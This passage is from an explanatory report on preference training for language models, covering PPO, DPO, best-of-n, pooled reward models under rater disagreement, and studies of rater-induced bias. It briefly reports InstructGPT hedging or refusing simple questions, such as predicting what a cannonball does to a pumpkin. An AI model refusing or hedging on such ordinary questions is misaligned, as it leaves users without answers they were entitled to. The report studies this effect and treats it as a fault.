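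The formula also gives the possible gain in expected score. *Theoretical Limits* proves that this gain equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, from π_ref to π* and from π* to π_ref. In the example, this is 0.2 × (0.18 + 0.31), or 0.10, which matches the rise from 0.66 to 0.76. The paper also shows how a developer can estimate, before training, the gain a perfect optimiser would achieve. The estimate uses only the reference policy's answers, typically fewer than a thousand per prompt.

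### Approximating the solution with policy gradients

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient methods approach the solution by trial and error instead. InstructGPT used one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats these steps many times:

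1. Generate. The current policy answers a batch of prompts. It writes one token at a time, and every token needs a pass through the model, so this is often the slowest step.
2. Score. The reward model reads each finished answer and returns a number. This costs one pass through a second model.
3. Penalise. The developer subtracts β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the score. This requires a frozen copy of the reference policy in memory and a pass through it.
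4. Subtract a baseline. A value model estimates the penalised score that the policy usually gets on such a prompt, and only the difference from that estimate counts. It is one more network to store and train.
5. Update. Training raises the probability of answers that beat the baseline and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the margin. PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. Calculating the changes to all the parameters takes more memory than just running the model.

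In the example, the reference policy has an average score of 0.66, so at the start A beats the baseline by 0.14, B beats it by 0.02, and C falls short by 0.38. The first updates favour A strongly and B slightly. A's penalty grows as A becomes more common, and C's penalty turns into a bonus as C becomes rarer. At the solution π*, all three answers have the same penalised score, 0.723, so none beats the baseline and the policy stops changing.

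The baseline doesn't change the solution, but Rafailov and colleagues explain that without one, updates can vary so much between samples that learning becomes unstable. The value model that supplies the baseline can be hard to train. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers, uses no value model. It instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so it must generate several answers per prompt.

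The whole procedure was cheap compared with pretraining. OpenAI's largest model needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

Small choices in the software can change what training optimises. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled answers. The developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in step 3, or add it to the training loss, as GRPO does. Some combinations of estimator and placement give biased gradients, which differ on average from the gradient of the true penalty. Two of these biased combinations led to unstable training or collapse. GRPO's usual choice is also biased but trained stably. A particular training run may therefore have a slightly different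 target from the π* given by the formula.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula and avoids both the reward model and the sampling loop. Taking logarithms of π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β ln Z, so it cancels:

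P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ(β ln[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

The developer replaces π* with π, the policy being trained, and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] in place of the score.

The running example confirms the algebra. The solution multiplies A's original probability by 1.47 and B's by 0.81, so the implied scores are 0.2 × ln 1.47 = 0.08 and 0.2 × ln 0.81 = −0.04. Their difference is 0.12, the same as 0.80 − 0.68.

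Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implied score is zero and the loss on each comparison is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. Training resembles ordinary supervised learning and needs only the policy, a frozen reference policy and a fixed dataset.

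DPO was first tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

### When DPO and reward-model training agree

With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and models flexible enough to represent the true reward and the best policy, the two methods end at the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, keep the first two assumptions and relax the third. They judge each method by the value of the original objective under the true reward:

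| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | The methods tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy can't | Reward-model training does at least as well | Either may do better |

A weak reward model loses information that the policy can't recover later. This can happen when a small reward model is used to train a large assistant, as in InstructGPT. DPO avoids this loss because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. If the policy is the weaker model, a good reward model still helps the developer find the best policy that the weaker model can represent. DPO may miss that policy, because the one that fits the comparisons best may not have the highest reward.

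The methods differ further when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about k ln(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, but the result is a reason to keep a separate reward model even when DPO looks simpler.

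The most important practical difference is probably where the answers come from. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of answers rather than from what the policy currently writes. If the dataset compares A with B but never includes C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.736, 0.242 and 0.022 therefore has exactly the same loss as one with 0.075, 0.025 and 0.900, although the second gives C, which no rater judged, 90% of the time. A reward model would learn nothing about C from this dataset either. But policy-gradient training applies the KL penalty to the answers the policy actually gives, so it penalises the second policy more, because that policy is 1.15 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.18 for the first.

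Theorists call the missing property coverage. Kallus shows that coverage isn't a concern if the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the reference policy. But developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that generated its answers. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference policy. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the answers, but doesn't remove it.

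Another remedy is online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers. This requires a rater, or a model standing in for one, throughout training. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both standard methods in some cases where neither the reward model nor the policy is flexible enough. When the reward model is good but the policy is weak, online DPO can't make up for the weak policy, even with carefully designed sampling of answers.

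### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which requires no further training of the assistant. The reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

In the example with n = 2, the user gets C only if both draws are C, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04. The user gets A unless neither draw is A, so A has probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and B has the remaining 0.21. The expected score is 0.754 and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.165. No policy with that divergence can have an expected score above 0.755, so one extra draw achieves nearly the best possible score for that divergence.

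Theory suggests this isn't a coincidence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under fairly general conditions that the divergence of best-of-n selection is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier work had often treated as exact. For n = 2, this upper bound is 0.19. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum become equivalent as answers get longer, but it assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the reward adds up token by token, neither of which is true of real language models.

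Experiments support this. *Theoretical Limits* measured the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n was on or near the limit throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The experiment measured success with the reward model, so it shows how well each method optimises a score, not how much people like the results. This measure is also somewhat unfair to DPO, which does not use the reward model.

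The drawback is that every user request requires generating n answers and scoring each with the reward model, and n has to grow exponentially with the divergence. The strongest optimisation in the experiment needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. A developer can avoid this repeated computation by training the assistant to imitate the selected answers, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling.

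Choosing one answer also requires less accuracy from a reward model than shaping a whole distribution does. Kang proves that with n comparisons, the loss from picking the wrong top answer shrinks exponentially in n, while the known error bounds for recovering all of π* shrink only like 1/n. The proof assumes that the best answer leads the others by a fixed margin. This assumption is hardest to justify where raters are almost evenly split, because the fitted scores are then nearly equal.

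### What InstructGPT showed

InstructGPT made this method standard. Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred its answers 73% of the time to those of the same model with supervised fine-tuning alone, which suggests that training on comparisons added a good deal to what the model had learned from demonstrations.

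Most of the prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the updates.

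Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the raters' judgements. The model sometimes hedged on simple questions, for instance by refusing to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. A reward model can therefore apply a preference that raters express in one context to prompts where few of them would want it.

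### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons now have a narrower role. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that preference training mainly affects style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and improves ability less. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on those tasks.

The training loop has changed less than the source of the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the loop with either a reward model or a verifier (an automatic check) providing the score. AI feedback can also provide it, for instance when a language model grades an answer against a rubric written for that prompt. An advantage of rubrics is that the size of a score is meaningful, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

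The 2026 training summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI still list data from people, but they don't show how much it influences the finished models.

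## What a single reward model does when people disagree

Unlimited data from a perfectly representative panel would solve the sampling problems, but a single reward model would still misrepresent what the panel wants. Its loss depends only on how often each answer wins, and that share is an average over everyone who judged the pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability. If group g makes up a share η_g of the raters, it is

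p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Σ η_g p_g(y₁ ≻ y₂), summed over the groups.

In the back-pain example with κ = 5, group 1 prefers A to B in 82% of comparisons and group 2 in 5%. The pooled figure is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 66%. A single population in which everybody valued A 0.14 more than B would produce the same figure, but in the example group 1 values A 0.3 more than B and group 2 values it 0.6 less. More data makes the 66% more precise without showing whether it comes from one population with a mild preference or two groups that disagree.

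### Ranking answers by how often they win

With only two answers, the reward model can reproduce the pooled figure exactly. With three, it usually can't:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled | Best-fitting reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 82% | 5% | 66% | 62% |
| A beats C | 99% | 1% | 79% | 83% |
| B beats C | 95% | 12% | 79% | 75% |

The fitted model gets every pair wrong, but it gets each answer's average win rate right: 73% for A, 56% for B and 21% for C. This follows from the loss. At the minimum, no change to a single answer's score can improve the fit, which requires for every answer a that

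Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a ≻ c), summed over the other answers c.

The left side rises with a's score, so an answer that wins more often in total must get a higher score. Pooled fitting therefore ranks answers by their Borda count, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

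The same paper treats disagreement as one kind of *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the criterion they had in mind and their random errors.

DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choice model. The Stanford chapter shows that if the developer draws the competing answers from the reference policy, an answer's count becomes its win rate against that policy's typical output. Oversampling long or controversial answers changes the count, which can change the ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how the developer sampled the pairs and on the choice model and loss.

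The ranking can even depend on an answer that nobody puts first. Suppose 60% of raters rank X above Y above Z, the other 40% rank Y above Z above X, and nobody makes mistakes. If the developer compares only X and Y, X wins. Adding Z, which everyone considers worse than Y, puts Y first, with an average win rate of 70% compared with 60% for X. X's supporters could reverse this by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

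### When strength of preference is lost

Suppose 60% of people assign X a utility of 0.6 and Y a utility of 0.5, while the other 40% assign X 0 and Y 1. Y has the higher average utility, 0.70 compared with 0.36 for X. With κ = 5, the first group chooses X 62% of the time, because its two utilities are close, and the second group almost always chooses Y. Y therefore wins 62% of all comparisons. With κ = 50, the first group chooses X 99% of the time, and X wins 60% of all comparisons.

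The result switches at a κ of about 16. More careful raters make the outcome worse for the average person here, because the first group's inconsistency was the only sign of how little its members cared.

The resulting loss has no upper limit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people value an answer 1 unit more than the alternative and 30% value it M units less. With κ = 1, the answer wins at least 0.7 × σ(1) = 51% of comparisons, so the reward model prefers it however large M is.

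Aouad and colleagues also derive how much weight pooled fitting gives each person, assuming that utility is linear in an answer's features and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The weight is the average variance of the person's choices, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone who chooses 50:50 and about 0.01 for someone who chooses 99:1. Under these assumptions, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so that person's influence levels off but does not vanish. People with strong preferences end up with about one vote each, however much they care. Their conclusion that pooled fitting ignores the people who care most is therefore an overstatement.

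Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting ranks answers by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. This assumption fits random error better than disagreement about values, which tends to concentrate on particular answers. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions assistant has mostly well-off customers. Most customers would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

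Whether that is a defect depends on the developer's aims. The same paper points out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues use the averaging of choice probabilities to derive a lower bound on how much a group loses. They measure the distance between two groups as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing a given answer, so groups 1 and 2 are 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77 apart on A and B.

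Their Lemma 1 assumes unlimited data, a score that is linear in features of length at most D, and a reward model that reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. (The table above shows that the last assumption can fail.) It also assumes that some group u is farther than every other group from a comparison group j. Let ε be the distance from u to j minus the distance from the next-farthest group to j. If φ* are the reward parameters that fit the pooled data and φ_u those that fit group u alone, then

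‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D.

The proof first shows that the other groups shift the pooled probabilities at least ε(1 − η_u) away from group u's own. It then shows that, because the features are bounded, choice probabilities can't move that far unless the parameters move too. In the example, ε(1 − η_u) for group 2 is 0.77 × 0.8 = 0.62, which is the gap between its 5% and the pooled 66%, up to rounding.

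Theorem 1 extends this to the trained policy. It defines a group's alignment gap as the value of the best policy for that group minus the value of the policy trained on the pooled reward, where value means the group's utility minus the KL penalty. The bound is

gap ≥ [λ / (64 β² L)] × ε(1 − η_u) / D².

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and L is 1/c, where every policy gives each answer a probability of at least c. The guaranteed loss is larger for more distinctive groups and for smaller ones. It falls as β rises, because a stronger penalty keeps every policy closer to the reference.

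The formula contains an error, because the last step of the proof should square all of Lemma 1's bound but leaves ε(1 − η_u) unsquared. Since this product is below 1, the correct bound is smaller. The bound also shrinks as c shrinks, and a language model gives most possible token strings a probability very close to zero. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In the paper's experiments with simulated raters, a single reward model's accuracy on one group's choices fell from 70% to 42% as that group shrank from half the raters to one in eleven.

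"Impossibility" here means a policy trained on one pooled reward can't serve a distinctive group as well as a policy made for that group. It doesn't mean pooled training is worse than other ways of training a single model. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy for group 1 gives A 88% of the time, and the ideal policy for group 2 gives C 82% of the time. No single policy can do both, including one trained with Chakraborty and colleagues' own max-min objective.

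Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy is a better test of whether pooled training harms anyone. If the developer divides the fitted scores by κ and again uses β = 0.2, the trained policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Group 1's utility rises from 0.73 under the reference policy to 0.87, but group 2's falls from 0.38 to 0.21, so group 2 would have been better off without any preference training.

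### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a small change to the loss. The usual loss tries to match the percentage by which each answer wins. The sign estimator only tries to rank the answers in each pair the way most raters did, by maximising

E[(2Y − 1) × sign(r(y₁) − r(y₂))],

where Y is 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard in general, so they replace the sign function with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. Nothing else in the pipeline changes.

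The method assumes that utilities are symmetric around the average, so for every person whose utility is some amount above it, another person's is equally far below. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the method only needs to learn the majority's choices to rank answers by average utility. Pooled fitting can still get this ranking wrong under the same assumption. The method learns more slowly, though. Its proven error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

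*The Sign Estimator* tested its method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted each person's choices between answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, although the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. It also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each. The paper's 2026 version also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

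The sign estimator can't help when a majority with mild preferences disagrees with a minority with strong ones, because such a population isn't symmetric. In the X and Y example with κ = 50, it chooses X, just as pooled fitting does. If the developer adds an answer Z that everyone likes slightly less than Y, pooled fitting switches to Y, which has the higher average, but the sign estimator still chooses X.

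Recovering strength of preference takes more information from raters. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) consider having each person judge the same pair several times. The developer can use the repeats to estimate each person's choice probability, convert it into a utility difference, and average the differences across people. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. This assumes that κ is known and equal for everyone, and that people judge afresh each time. Existing data falls far short of this design. An early release from LM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

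Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show that response times can also be used to recover the average preference. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for using ternary preferences instead of binary ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that using even a little information about who the raters are improves on pooled training.

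### Detecting hidden disagreement before training

Repeated questions, which separate rater error from real disagreement, can also measure how large the disagreement is. If p_i is the chance that person i prefers A to B, then

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 Var(p_i).

In the running example, people repeat their own choice between A and B 74% of the time but match a randomly chosen other person 55% of the time. In a uniform population with the same pooled figure of 66%, both rates would be 55%. Comparing these rates requires anonymous identifiers and enough time between repeats for people to forget their first answers.

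Without identifiers, a developer can check whether the pooled percentages are consistent with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 66% of the time and B beats C 79% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 79%. A mismatch like this shows that one Bradley–Terry score per answer can't explain the data. The cause could be disagreement between people, or it could be that choices don't follow the logistic curve.

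Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning works on a whole dataset. In one version, the reward model learns a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single score. The developer calculates r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers explain, and attributes the rest to hidden context. On Anthropic's HH data, r² was 0.89 for comparisons judged on helpfulness and 0.77 for those judged on harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when the two sets were combined without labels showing which was which.

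A low r² can also come from careless raters, because their errors count as hidden context. Different means and variances can also fit the same comparisons equally well, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves. That paper resolves the ambiguity by collecting two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether the answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Without such labels, r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

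*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects training prompts by "preference variance", which measures how much one reward model's predictions vary across pairs of answers, not how much people disagree. Where people are evenly split, a pooled reward model gives the answers similar scores, so preference variance is low. Keeping only the prompts with high preference variance could therefore remove many of the prompts people disagree about most.

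## What has gone wrong when raters were few or unlike the users

Pooling ratings distorts the result even when the panel mirrors the users, and real panels rarely do. Several studies have looked for the consequences in trained models, but most have trouble establishing the cause. If an assistant favours some people's opinions or words, the cause may be its raters, the instructions they followed, its pretraining text, the demonstrations it was trained to imitate, or the language model from which the developer built the reward model. A study can attribute the bias to the raters only if it changes them and holds everything else fixed, and few studies do this.

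### Opinions move towards some groups

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) began this line of research by comparing the answers of 60 demographic groups to US polling questions with those of language models, some trained on human feedback and some not. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) extended the comparison to other countries, measuring how closely open models matched people's answers to 245 survey questions in seven countries before and after post-training. The pretrained Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 percentage points better than American opinion, while the chat version matched American opinion 3.5 points better. The pretrained model matched American opinion 0.3 points better than Jordanian opinion, and the chat version 4.5 points better. The gaps between the US and Germany and between the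 US and Australia did not change significantly.

Three of the four chat models learned from comparisons that GPT-4 made, so it is hard to blame American raters. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, did have human raters, but Meta hadn't released the intermediate version needed to separate their influence from that of supervised fine-tuning.

Another of Ryan and colleagues' tests suggests that raters were not the main cause of a gap in accuracy between English dialects. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. The pretrained models did about equally badly on all three dialects, but after post-training the gap reached 17.1 points in one case. Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2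 for Indian. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

Newer models show a related problem. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B. The pretrained versions came closer to real survey answers in every test. The post-trained versions' outputs were 8 to 14 times more alike, and sampling more randomly didn't restore the variety. The post-trained versions lost range more than they moved towards one group, but this still disadvantages people with less common opinions.

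*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to 493 US polling questions, then compared the resulting distributions with the answers of 60 groups. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Less-educated people from the American South were closest. The study can't show why, because the models differ in both training data and base model. A group whose members spread their answers evenly will also look close to any reward model that gives the answers similar scores.

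A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased assistant. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind the Starling assistant on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll. The assistant trained with it showed almost no trace of this ranking and kept its base model's preferences, probably because such questions rarely came up in training.

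The best evidence that lopsided data shifts models' opinions comes from an experiment without live raters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used polling questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on these sets with five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. Only the mixture changed within each comparison, so pretraining and instructions can't explain the differences between the resulting models.

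All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it sided with either party. The effect persisted when the researchers looked at the model's full distribution of answers rather than only its top choice. Letting the model reason before answering brought the proportion close to that in the data. On questions outside the training data, the model's opinions moved in the same direction, but less.

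The damage was also hard to undo. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed an existing leaning, but DPO on balanced data left it almost intact, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some training sequences that included GRPO never restored the balance. The leaning also spread to smaller models trained on the biased model's answers to ordinary tasks, even though these included no opinion questions. One developer's unbalanced data can therefore affect other developers' models.

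The weakness of this experiment is that it treats each group as unanimous and gives the model a clear signal about opinions, which ordinary comparisons rarely provide. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, often within the first tenth of training. One popular dataset made the models mostly neutral, and another, meant only to teach models to follow instructions, made them mostly supportive.

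Preference training on two common datasets then changed the model's stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style. Climate change was an exception, with the share of supportive answers rising by 20 points with PPO and 27 with a variant of DPO. Here too, the choice of answers limits how much raters can change the model. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO strongly reinforced stances the model already held and moved it partway towards others. PPO still had almost no effect at the usual KL penalty.

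A reward model's values also depend on the pretrained model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Google's open Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings. They then had the reward models score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama's reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma's to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models, which one developer had trained on the same data, the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked "Love" first.

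The gap narrowed during training, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. Even then, a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two models. Single words are a narrow test, but both models were trained on the same raters' choices, so those choices can't have caused the gap. A developer with a small dataset may end up with a model whose values come more from the base model than from the panel.

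A developer can look for the source of a shift by giving the same survey to the pretrained, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of a model. If the shift first appears after preference training, that suggests it came from the comparisons or the reward model. Training a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons can help show which.

### Raters' wording spreads to every user

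Chat assistants became known for overusing words such as "delve", and one popular explanation was that the words came from the people who rated their answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this explanation. They gave the first halves of about 10,000 medical abstracts to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each continue them. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the pretrained version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version, and all but one of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

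Next, they recruited 400 people through Prolific in Global South countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. The participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is tiny, but training can magnify it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate is a score difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. The formula for the trained policy divides this difference by β, so training multiplies the odds of the wordier abstract over the plainer one by 1.6 when β = 0.2 and by almost seven when β = 0.05.

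The experiment doesn't show that the raters' background is responsible, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward say they can't separate the effects of dialect, age and location from those of the task itself. Anyone skimming an unfamiliar abstract, wherever they grew up, may take certain words as a sign of quality. The tuned version of Llama had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which could have introduced some of the words. The preference also didn't hold for every word. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI.

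*Not X, but When* (2026) suggests that raters are not the whole explanation. It measures how often models use a stock Mandarin construction that commercial models overuse. The construction appeared between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in the commercial models' answers, compared with 0.9 in human writing. In 12 open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some pretrained only and others with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, the rate was between 0 and 1.4, and ten of the 12 were below 0.5. So preference training doesn't always produce the habit. The cause is probably something in the commercial companies' data or methods, and their raters are one of several possibilities.

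*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give text from their own base model slightly higher scores than other reward models do, even after accounting for the training data. A reward model can therefore preserve a style that no rater asked for.

A developer can easily measure the symptom by comparing the model's word frequencies with those in human writing on the same subject and in the pretrained model's output. To show that raters caused it, the developer would need two panels of raters from different backgrounds to judge the same pairs of responses under the same instructions.

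### Different groups' ratings produce different models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating the effect of who the raters were. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Everyone received the same definitions of these qualities. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761, mostly about gender and written by an open model without safety filters.

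People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, after adjustment for other traits. Conservative participants rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then compared two groups at a time by using DPO to fine-tune a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings per group. They repeated each comparison with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between white and Black raters' models was 4.6 points. The groups that rated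 emotional awareness more generously produced the models that scored lower on it. One possible reason is that raters who approve of most answers provide less information for distinguishing good answers from bad.

The base model, definitions and amount of data were the same for both groups in each comparison, so the raters are the most likely cause. But each answer had only about three raters, so two groups will often have rated different answers from the pool. Another limitation is that GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if men and women disagree about what is toxic, any judgment that one model is less toxic already favors one group's view. Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so the study doesn't show a difference between countries.

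The same experiments show that the handling of ratings can matter more than who gave them. This table gives the change in toxicity compared with a model that had no fine-tuning:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
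| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Replacing the full set of ratings with a majority vote led to a loss of 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Some of that loss may be due to having less data. Requiring full agreement, for example, discards about 85% of the answers. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

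How much the choice of raters matters also depends on their instructions. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticise Anthropic for leaving its raters in 2022 to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They present no experiment, but the less a developer specifies, the more the result depends on whom it hired. A dataset collected under one set of instructions can't show how much the instructions and the raters each contributed.

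### Feedback buttons reward flattery

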